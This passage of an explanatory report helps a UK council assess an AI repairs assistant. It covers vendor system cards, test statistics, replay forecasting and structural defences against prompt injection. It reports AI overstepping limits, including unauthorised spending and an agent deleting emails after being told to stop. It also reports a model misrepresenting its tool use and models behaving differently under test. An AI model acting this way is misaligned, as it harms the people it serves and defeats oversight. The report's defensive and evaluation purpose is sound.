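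A deployer can rely more on the bad results in a vendor's card than on the good ones. OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes spends money without permission, and the council needs few assumptions to conclude that this can happen and take precautions. OpenAI also reports no successful attacks on dots, but the council can draw conclusions about its own assistant from that result only if all four assumptions hold. Bad results are also more believable, because vendors have a commercial reason to publish good results and less reason to publish bad ones. A card is therefore most useful as a list of things to test for and guard against.

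### How much vendors disclose

Few vendors publish this much. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly exercise led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, their models and how people use them. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall reflects new companies and revised indicators, so it overstates how much any one vendor reduced its disclosure. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The council found the same gap on training data in the Astra card.

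The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could earn full marks by accurately describing an unsafe model.

Vendors also publish safety frameworks. Unlike system cards, which report what vendors found, these are policies on how they intend to identify and manage catastrophic risks from future models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

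Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest on governance, at 20% against 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on unmeasurable words like "severe".

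Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring has limits. They assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and the scores involve judgement. A company may also behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The scoring criteria are partly the team's own, because one member was the lead author of the earlier paper that proposed them. The scores go out of date quickly because companies revise their frameworks.

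A vendor's policy on bioweapons matters to the council partly because it can affect continuity of service. If the vendor finds something alarming in a model, it may restrict or withdraw it, and the repairs service would then stop or change overnight. A good framework would let customers predict when that might happen. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies reserve discretion over big decisions such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", and do not make clear who makes the final decision. The council should have a plan for losing the model at short notice, because it probably won't be able to predict this from the vendor's framework.

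### What EU law makes vendors tell the firms that build on their models

The EU requires vendors to disclose more to customers than the UK does. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required vendors of general-purpose models to give information to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. The information must be enough for those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.

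An annex sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Vendors may still protect trade secrets. The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice provides a standard form for this information. Vendors that sign the chapter commit to publishing a contact for requests and to answering reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

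A UK firm that sells a product in the EU is probably entitled to this information. Our council almost certainly isn't, because its assistant serves English tenants and it puts nothing on the EU market. It can still ask, and a vendor that has already completed the form for EU customers can send a copy with almost no extra work, although it has no duty to do so.

The form would fill some of the gaps the council found in the card, particularly on training data, but it would help less with dangerous or misaligned behaviour. The Act requires vendors of the most powerful models to document their safety evaluations, but that documentation is for the EU's AI Office and is not on the minimum list for customers. The safety frameworks that vendors write under the code also go to the AI Office and are not on that list. A UK reader can learn more about frameworks through California's SB-53, which requires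 large frontier developers to publish theirs. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

### A card that the customer designs

Vendors decide what goes into a system card. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed that the customer decide instead. They worked at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They drew on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and on a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

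The proposal begins with a template for a system card, which the supplier and the national security customer fill in together. Its sections cover legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and matters that need rechecking later. The completed card becomes the assurance case, the central document of evidence that the system meets the customer's requirements. To support the card, guidance sets out how strong the evidence must be, the agency trains staff to judge it, and contract clauses require suppliers to disclose information they would prefer to withhold.

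This would put the housing council's questions to the vendor before the council signed anything. It would also help the many customers who can't tell good evidence from bad, which a published card does not do. Several of Powell and Oswald's recommendations concern people and skills, and a department would gain nothing from even perfect cards if nobody there could understand them.

The proposal does not go into specific technologies such as large language models, and Powell and Oswald wanted further work on how well it applied to real cases. They asked agencies and suppliers to try it in place of existing model cards. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, an entry in the government's online collection of assurance techniques, lists two more limitations: the method needs a wide range of expertise and a good deal of staff time, and it depends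 on suppliers who may not want to share everything. The entry describes no completed card or trial results, so the idea's usefulness remains largely untested. GCHQ already uses something similar in its Bailo cards, described earlier, but it has specialists to review them.

Powell and Oswald planned for customers who have no relationship with the supplier. Such a customer has to collect and assess all the evidence itself, and the council is in much the same position. It could still use the headings, and complete most of the legal section and some of the performance section from its own records. The supply-chain section would have large gaps. A dated record that the council asked the vendor about training data and got no answer is worth keeping because, under the security code discussed earlier, it would support the written justification for using a poorly documented model.

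### What a contract can add

Powell and Oswald wanted bespoke clauses because a contract can oblige the vendor to do something in future, whereas a document describes what the vendor has already done. Ordinary API customers rarely negotiate such clauses. They accept the vendor's standard terms online, which usually exclude any guarantee that the model's output is accurate and cap the vendor's liability at an amount based on what the customer has paid.

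Suppose the assistant costs the council 3p a conversation, or £6,000 a year. If the liability cap were one year's fees, seven mistaken £900 call-outs would exceed it. £6,000 a year is also too little to persuade a large vendor to rewrite its terms or let the council's auditors into its offices.

Data protection law requires vendors to give customers some rights, whatever the customer's bargaining power. Besides providing the compliance information and breach reports described earlier, a vendor that acts as the council's processor must allow audits, including inspections, and must tell the council before it brings in another company to process the data. Vendors usually offer an independent auditor's report instead of a visit. These rights cover the handling of personal data, so they don't entitle anyone to examine why the model recommended the wrong engineer.

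Large regulated customers can get more from a vendor. The PRA expects banks to secure rights of access, audit and information when they outsource important services, so a vendor that wants their business must be ready to respond to requests for these rights. The rights would help a bank investigate an outage or a security failure, but they are unlikely to extend to the model's weights or training data.

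Incident reporting is patchier when personal data is not involved. According to the Astra card, OpenAI's monitoring can automatically alert enterprise customers when it detects possible misalignment in their own traffic. The council should switch these alerts on if its account allows, but it would not learn from them that the same model had misbehaved at another customer.

The council can still ask for a few things that cost the vendor very little:

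- a written statement of which model, interface and safeguards the council is buying, and which system card covers them
- notice before any of those change, with time to retest (how much notice customers get in practice is a matter for a later section)
- notice when the vendor corrects a result in the card that the council has relied on
- a report within 24 hours of a security incident affecting the service, and a later one on any serious misbehaviour by the same model elsewhere
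- the right to leave without penalty if the vendor withdraws or substantially changes the model

A vendor may well refuse the last two requests, but it has less reason to refuse the first. If its sales team cannot say which system card covers its product, that is useful for the council to know.

If the council buys the assistant from a housing-software company, it should put these requests to that company, which may have more leverage with the vendor. The company can pass on only the rights it has obtained itself. If it promises the council 30 days' notice but the vendor owes it none, the council can at best expect compensation when notice is not given. The council should therefore ask to see the relevant terms of the company's contract with the vendor.

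## What can tests of the application prove?

The council can learn from a system card that a model sometimes spends money without permission, but it has to test the repairs assistant to find out how often this happens when the assistant handles tenants' emails. It needs only API access from the vendor to do this. It sends the assistant many emails, checks the results and counts the mistakes. What the count proves depends on which emails the council used, how well it spotted mistakes and how rare the mistakes are.

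### Testing the repairs assistant, step by step

The council first lists the harms it wants to look for, in terms of what would happen to a tenant. The assistant might give the wrong deadline for a repair, treat a smell of gas as routine, book a contractor without approval, reveal a neighbour's address or refuse a reasonable request. Making such a list can take up much of the time available. In early 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired 17 organisations that used AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the participants spent so long deciding what to test, and how, that most ran only a few hundred test cases.

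Next the council needs test cases. Thirteen of the 17 Singapore projects had trouble finding or generating suitable ones. The council is better placed because tenants have been emailing it about repairs for years. It can draw a random sample of these emails, remove names and addresses, and ask housing officers to write down what a correct reply must contain. Reusing the emails is itself a use of personal data, so it belongs in the impact assessment. Testing only on emails picked because they are tricky will reveal faults, but it can't give a failure rate. Public test sets can help with general questions. CitizenQuery-UK, released by the ODI, a non-profit that promotes open data, contains questions that citizens might ask about government services, but it won't contain this council's repairs policy.

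The council should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any replies, because the choice can change the result a great deal. The Singapore report gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure of whether an answer sticks to its source. Some versions require the source to support every statement, while others only require it not to contradict any. If the assistant tells a tenant that engineers always carry identification, and the policy doesn't mention this, the reply fails the first version and passes the second. An output can also score well overall despite an error that makes it useless, such as the wrong number of polyps in a summary of a colonoscopy report. The council should therefore fail any reply that gives a wrong deadline.

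It then runs the complete application with its live instructions, search tool and filters, but with a dummy booking tool that records requests without sending anyone out. It should run each email several times, because a model can answer the same email differently each time.

Ordinary software can mark some of the results, such as whether the assistant tried to make a £900 booking without approval. It can also check the intermediate steps. At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, an application extracted facts from medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The application's tester compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, then used a script to run those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines, which showed where an error had started. The council could also check separately whether the search tool found the right page of the policy and whether the model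 quoted it correctly.

A person could read the remaining replies, but at two minutes each, 3,000 would take 100 hours. Many testers therefore give the job to a second language model, known as a judge. Judges marked results in 13 or 14 of the Singapore projects (the report gives both figures), and people usually checked some of their marks. PwC, one of the testing firms, warned that a judge might be biased if it shares an underlying model with the application, though PwC had not seen this in its own work.

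### Marking the marker

A judge's mistakes can swamp the ones it is looking for. Suppose 1% of the assistant's replies are wrong, and the judge catches 80% of wrong replies but also flags 1% of good ones. In 3,000 replies it would correctly flag 24 of the 30 wrong ones, and wrongly flag about 30 of the good ones. The council would see a failure rate of 1.8%, and more than half of the "failures" would be fine. If it knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the figure:

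true failure rate ≈ (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (1.8% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 1%.

To measure false alarms, housing officers can mark a few hundred of the same replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The detection rate is harder to measure because a few hundred random replies may contain only two or three real mistakes. The council can instead plant mistakes in 100 correct replies, by changing "24 hours" to "five days" or removing the gas emergency number, and count how many the judge catches. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test probably overstates the detection rate slightly.

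### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the council tests 3,000 randomly chosen emails and finds no failures. If the assistant fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A larger *p* makes a clean run less likely, and the usual convention is to set the upper limit on *p* where that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

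| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a year this still allows, in 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 2 |

The true rate may be far below the limit. The council knows only that if the rate were 0.1% or more, a test of 3,000 emails would have had at least a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A single failure would still leave the council with a useful limit, but would raise it to about 4.7/*n*, which is 0.16% or roughly 320 conversations a year.

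Most deployers could not manage the 300,000 tests in the last row of the table. At the 3p a conversation assumed earlier, the tests would cost the council £9,000, which it might be able to afford. But marking them by hand would take 10,000 hours, and the council would need a year and a half of emails to avoid using the same email twice.

Even specialists can get this arithmetic wrong. A guest article in the Singapore report, by the co-founder of a testing company, says about 10,000 prompts are needed to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of catching it.

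Engineers faced the same limit long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that must fail less than once in about a billion hours. Testing one copy for that long would take over 100,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that if testing is the only evidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of getting through the same period again. The council handles 3,000 conversations in five and a half days, so on that reasoning a test of 3,000 conversations without a failure gives it about an even chance of getting through its first five and a half days without one.

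A test with no failures is an even weaker basis for claiming an improvement. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works for a security company's research lab, considers a set of 520 test prompts, the size of a popular public benchmark. By the 3/*n* rule, no failures in 520 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.58%. The result barely distinguishes a model that fails 0.1% of the time from one that fails half as often, because the worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to produce it, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in practice. Two thousand runs of a model typically produced no failures both before and after extra training meant to make it safer, so they couldn't show whether the training had worked.

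### When the rule breaks down

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the council runs 300 emails ten times each, it has 3,000 results. But if failures depend mostly on the email, repeat runs add almost no information, and the limit is nearer 1% (3/300) than 0.1% (3/3,000). If no test fails, the council can't tell how strongly failures would cluster by email, so it is safer to count emails than results. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) similarly treats its 2,705 runs as repeated observations of a small set of tasks and calculates its margins of error by task. None of its comparisons between methods reached statistical significance.

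*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results and shows that AI developers don't all count in the same way. An OpenAI figure covered repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic figure counted whole tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a task as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader can't turn any of these results into a failure rate without knowing the developer's method. If the council finds no failures in its own tests, it should record how many emails it tested, how it chose them and what it counted as a failure.

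The rule also assumes that the marker catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*, so after 3,000 tests with no detected failures, there could still be up to 250 bad conversations a year instead of 200.

If the council rewrites the instructions after a failure and runs the same emails again until they all pass, it has fitted the assistant to those emails and needs fresh ones to learn how the assistant handles others. The limit also applies only to the version that the council tested, so the council has to test again whenever the system prompt or the model changes.

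The sample also has to resemble real use. Emails from July contain few reports of frozen pipes. Tenants may write differently once they know that software will answer them, so old emails to staff are an imperfect guide to the first months of service.

### Looking where the danger is

Suppose 100 tenants a year report a smell of gas. That's one conversation in 2,000, so a random sample of 3,000 would include only one or two of them, and a sample with no failures would be almost no evidence about how the assistant handles gas reports. To show by random sampling that the assistant mishandles no more than one gas report a year, the council would need about 600,000 tests without a failure. It could instead write 300 different emails that mention gas and test the assistant on those. If it passes all 300, the limit on its failure rate for gas reports is 1%, or one a year. This requires 2,000 times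 fewer tests, but it works only if the invented emails resemble the ones frightened tenants send.

Researchers are trying to automate more of the search for rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) adapts an engineering method that learns which problems a model is most likely to get wrong, tests more of those, and adjusts the result to give an overall failure rate. A deployer could do a crude version by testing more of its difficult emails and weighting the results for each type of email by how often that type occurs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* reverses part of the effect of a model's extra training so that rare failures become common enough to count. This requires the scores the model gives to possible next words before and after that training, and a customer of a closed model generally can't get them.

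A good attacker can also find more with fewer tests. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. Ordinary testing for a one-in-a-thousand failure would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much. These percentages are invented, and a council wouldn't know the real ones for a firm it hired. It could get some idea by asking the firm to attack a second copy of the assistant with the protections removed. If the firm can't break that copy, its failure to break the real one is very weak evidence that the real one is safe.

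### What tests of real applications have found

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on a task close to that of the GP surgery's AI scribe, discussed earlier: writing clinical notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. The team ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, changing the instructions or the process between experiments, and recruited 50 doctors to mark the results. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for relevant information that the note had left out, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

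Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support, and 84 of these errors were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly omitted 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. Doctors sign whole notes, so the rate per note is more relevant than the rate per sentence. The 450 notes averaged about one major unsupported statement for every five notes and two major omissions for every three, although some notes probably had several and others none.

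The 1.47% figure also combines results from 18 different setups, so it isn't the error rate of any product that a surgery could buy. In one experiment, the team had the model break the transcript into separate facts before writing the note. Major inventions rose to 25, compared with 4 in an earlier experiment, and the team abandoned the idea. An instruction that seems sensible can increase errors, so the council should test changes to its own system prompt.

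Other comparisons in the study are less secure. Asgari and colleagues report that better instructions cut major inventions by 75%, from 4 to 1. But if the two sets of instructions were equally good, chance alone would split five errors at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The fall in major omissions, from 24 to 10, is more convincing. The study also has a commercial connection, since TORTUS, a company that sells software for clinical notes, calls it "our paper" in *CREOLA* (2025).

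A surgery couldn't safely use the figure from a study of another product either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research of this kind, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two of them tested the model on data from outside the institutions or populations involved in developing it. Reported rates of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

The tests of GOV.UK Chat were closer to the council's own work. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. Staff scored 1,084 questions and answers from the first pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the second. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for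 this testing, including whether answers follow the retrieved pages and whether they omit necessary details. Subject experts and model judges both marked the answers.

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service credits its own data scientists and better models, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The standard is strict, because an answer that covers only part of a question can count as inaccurate. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 answers reviewed in the second pilot, the sampling error would be under two percentage points either way. In the weeks after a quiet launch in March 2026, the service handled more than 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that it performed as well as in the pilot, but gives no figures.

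An average across all topics can hide poor accuracy on one of them. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions, including whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said no, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) says the results suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax, though from a much smaller sample. The council could have the same problem with emails about damp. If these make up one email in twenty, an assistant that gets 60% of them right and 97% of the others would still score 95% overall. The council should therefore report results for each type of repair, and test enough emails of each type to make the figures meaningful.

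The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and its safeguards stopped all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the success rate could still be up to 0.6%, but the rule fits badly here. One person may have made many of the attempts, and the count presumably includes only those that were recognised. Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts may be better. A minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), reports that AISI, the government's AI testing body, and Anthropic, the vendor, both helped to build the safeguards and attack the system, and few councils could expect that much help.

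### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A deployer with a running service can use its logs to forecast how a different model would behave. OpenAI researchers tried this on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. They then had an unreleased model write the next reply and used another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from sexual content to deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. The forecast was the share of replies that contained misbehaviour. After OpenAI released the new model, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations and compared the results with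 the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 model releases. For three of them, the researchers made the comparison in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they revised them after the model's release.

The forecasts were good at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For 13 of the cases in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, OpenAI also had results from its usual set of difficult prompts. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. Forecasts of the actual rates were mostly within a factor of two to five. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates their accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times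 more common than others and almost any sensible method would get their rough order right. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well on average. Replaying conversations did better mainly where the rates had changed.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies in which the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, and they found 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, and they estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

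The council could copy most of this. Before switching models, it would take 10,000 recent conversations, cut each one off after a tenant's message, and have the new model answer inside the real application, without sending the replies. The booking tool would return whatever it returned the first time, or a plausible invented answer if the new model asked for something different. Staff and a judge would mark the results, and the council would record the rate it expects for each harm. A month after the switch, it would mark a sample of live replies in the same way and compare the rates with those it expected. At 3p each, the 10,000 replies would cost about £300, plus the marking.

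The council would find it easier than OpenAI to make its replay closely match the live service, because it has one application with a few simple tools. It would lack the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI's checker could read, but that may not matter much. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the checker in a test on public conversations, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference.

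The council's own logs are also better evidence than anybody else's. Forecasts from the public conversations, which dated from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI excluded customers' API traffic from the study, so even a perfect forecast of this kind in a system card would describe ChatGPT users rather than tenants reporting broken boilers.

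A replay covers only the next reply, so it can't show how a tenant would have responded to the new model's answer, or whether the conversation would have gone wrong three messages later. It can also miss failures too rare to appear in its sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The council's replay of 10,000 could easily miss something that happens 20 times a year.

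### Which claims the tests can support

Application tests are good at measuring ordinary accuracy. If 5% of replies misstate the policy, a random sample of 1,000 will put the rate between about 3.7% and 6.5%, which is precise enough to decide whether staff need to check every reply. Refusals are just as easy to count, and the council should report them alongside accuracy, because an assistant can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. Testers at Changi Airport measured how many of the requests their chatbot refused should have been answered. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If its 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, it answers about 79% of all in-scope questions accurately.

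Tests can also show whether the assistant treats some tenants worse than others. The council sends pairs of emails reporting the same fault, one in fluent English and one in a learner's English, and compares how often the assistant marks each kind as urgent. One of the Singapore projects tested a tool for screening job candidates by calculating impact ratios for sex, race and the two combined. An impact ratio is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If the assistant marked 40% of the fluent emails and 30% of the others as urgent, the ratio would be 0.75.

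The council would need large samples to detect small differences between groups. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the assistant makes mistakes with 8% of one group's emails and 5% of another's, it would need about 1,060 unrelated emails from each group, though matched pairs usually need fewer. The council also has to think of comparing the groups. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Singapore's draft guide to testing applications covered four risks: invented content, undesirable content, data disclosure and attacks. It did not yet cover unfair treatment.

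Testing for leaks of tenants' data is cheaper. The council adds a fictional tenant with an unusual address to its files, then tries to get the assistant to reveal the address. Software can search every reply for it, so 30,000 attempts would cost about £900 and need almost no marking. The search would miss a hint such as "the flat above the chemist". The test also can't show whether the model memorised anything about real tenants in training.

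The hardest failures to test for are rare ones whose trigger nobody can name in advance. The council can write 300 emails about gas because it knows gas is dangerous, but it can't write tests for an unknown combination of words that makes the assistant book the same contractor forty times. Random sampling would need hundreds of thousands of emails to rule that failure out, and a larger sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In these cases, the council would do better to limit how many bookings the assistant can make in an hour than to keep testing.

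## Which protections can a deployer build and check for itself?

A software limit on how many bookings an assistant can make per hour works even if the assistant misreads an email, obeys an instruction hidden in an attachment or fails in a way nobody anticipated. An instruction in the system prompt not to make too many bookings works only if the model complies. Zhou and colleagues call protections that rely on the model's judgement "in-band" and those that ordinary software enforces outside the model "structural".

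The table applies this distinction to the repairs assistant. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs.

| Protection | On the repairs assistant | What it depends on | How the council checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Never book above £200 without approval" | The main model complying | Many test emails |
| Guard model | A second model screens each email and each draft reply | The guard model spotting the problem | Many test emails, harmless ones included |
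| Narrow permissions | The search tool opens only the sender's tenancy file | The council's access rules | Ask the tool for a neighbour's file |
| Spending limits | The booking tool refuses unapproved jobs above £200, or more than 40 a day | The council's code | Send it a £201 job, then a 41st job |
| Separation of untrusted text | The model that reads attachments has no tools | How the council connects the parts | Try to book from that model's account |
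| Required approval | An officer must release any larger booking | The code, and the officer's attention | Try to skip the step, and plant bad bookings |

Instructions are still worth writing, but a model can ignore them. In the OpenAI tests described earlier, a confirmation policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Luna's unauthorised transactions. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how an agent told to "confirm before acting" began deleting a safety researcher's emails and carried on when she told it to stop.

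### Limits the model cannot argue with

The council's software controls whether each booking the assistant requests goes ahead. If the software allows 40 unapproved bookings a day at up to £200 each, the assistant can spend at most £8,000 a day without approval, whatever the model does. At 10,000 bookings a year the council averages about 27 a day, so it would rarely reach the cap in normal weather. It might exceed the cap in a cold snap, so the software should pass any requests after the 40th to staff rather than drop them.

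The council can check this limit without involving the model. It sends requests for £199, £200 and £201 to the booking tool, and two simultaneous requests when only one place remains. It also tries a £900 job split into five of £180, and a price that leaves out VAT. The council learns more about the limit from a few dozen such tests than it would from thousands of emails, because the code applies the same rule every time.

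The £8,000 figure holds only if the assistant has no other way to spend money. If it can send email to any address, it can order work by writing to a contractor. The reply tool should therefore send messages only to the tenant whose case it is handling. The search tool needs a similar limit, and the council's software should identify the tenant from a login, because a sender can forge an email address or trick the model into using someone else's name.

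### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber security, recommends this kind of limit against prompt injection. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, compared prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command.

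A language model does not keep instructions and data apart in this way, so David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. He argues that developers cannot repair this flaw in a language model, as they can in an ordinary program, and that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should consider not using a language model for the task.

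He accepts that clearly marking outside text as data makes attacks harder. He is less confident in blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly, and he warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He puts most weight on safeguards that do not use a language model. One of these is a rule, taken from an online exchange between two developers, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

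Under this rule, the assistant may do for a tenant only what the tenant could already do. It may book a standard visit, which a tenant can get by reporting a fault, but it may not look up a neighbour or commission £900 of work. If the tenant attaches a contractor's quotation, the assistant is also reading the contractor's words. The contractor has no right to read tenancy files or award itself jobs, so the assistant should lose the tools for both while its input includes the quotation.

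Some designs go further and prevent the model that reads untrusted text from making decisions about tools. Zhou and colleagues describe one in which a first model writes a plan using only the trusted user's request, and an ordinary program carries out the plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose tools. This design doesn't quite fit the repairs assistant, because the tenant's email is both the request and the untrusted text.

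The council could instead write the plan itself. The model reads the email and fills in a form with the type of fault (from a list of 30), the urgency (one of three levels) and the dates that suit the tenant. The council's code looks up the address, takes the next contractor on the rota and sets the price. A hidden instruction to hire a particular firm would achieve nothing, because the form has no field for a firm. A hidden instruction could still make the model mark a dripping tap as an emergency, and if the council adds a box for notes to the engineer, the model could put any text in it.

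The design also makes the assistant less useful because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it rules out tasks in which the next step must depend on untrusted text. If a tenant forwards a letter from a gas company asking for access on a certain day, the form may have no place for the request, and an officer would then have to deal with it.

### Which published defences a customer can use

The November 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues gives some idea of how much a customer can do alone. They searched for studies published up to June 2026, narrowed 1,487 distinct records to 91, and added 29 by following citations and running extra searches. Of these 120 studies, 52 covered attacks, 18 were measurement studies or benchmarks, and 50 covered defences. One researcher classified them all, and a second independently classified 30 as a check. The two researchers agreed least on how thoroughly defences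 had been tested against adaptive attackers and on which defences customers could deploy. The team included only a representative selection of the large literature on model behaviour, so the counts describe only this collection.

Customers can deploy 20 of the 50 defences without the vendor's help. These include seven that screen, mark or alter the text going into or out of the model, four that isolate parts of the application from each other, and five that disguise sensitive information before it leaves the customer. The other 30 defences, including every cryptographic or hardware method of protecting customers from the vendor, require the vendor to change the model or the servers that run it.

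The council can use a simple version of the disguising method. It knows the tenant's name and address from its own records, so its software can replace them with a reference number before calling the API and put them back afterwards. The vendor would still see that there is a baby in a cold flat, and any other names the tenant mentions.

The evidence for many defences is thin. The review includes 20 defences of model behaviour (a different 20, since some of these need the vendor). Only 5 had a full test against adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and adjust to it. Another 7 had a partial test and 8 had none. Many published filters failed when independent researchers ran such tests. Researchers had tried only 15 of the 50 defences on a live commercial service, whereas 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies used one. A council buying a filter should therefore ask the seller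 who has attacked it, how much they knew about it and how many attempts they had.

None of the 50 defences deals with runaway cost, although customers pay by the token. In one test that Zhou and colleagues cite, planted text made a reasoning model up to 46 times slower without changing its answer. If the cost rose by the same factor, a 3p conversation would cost £1.38, and neither the tenant nor an officer would see anything wrong with the reply. The council can limit the length of each response, cap monthly spending and set an alert for unusually expensive conversations.

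### How much refusing the guard model does

Suppose the council puts a guard model in front of the assistant and sends 100 hostile test emails, 69 of which end in a refusal. The guard may not be responsible for all 69, because the vendor has also trained the main model to refuse some requests.

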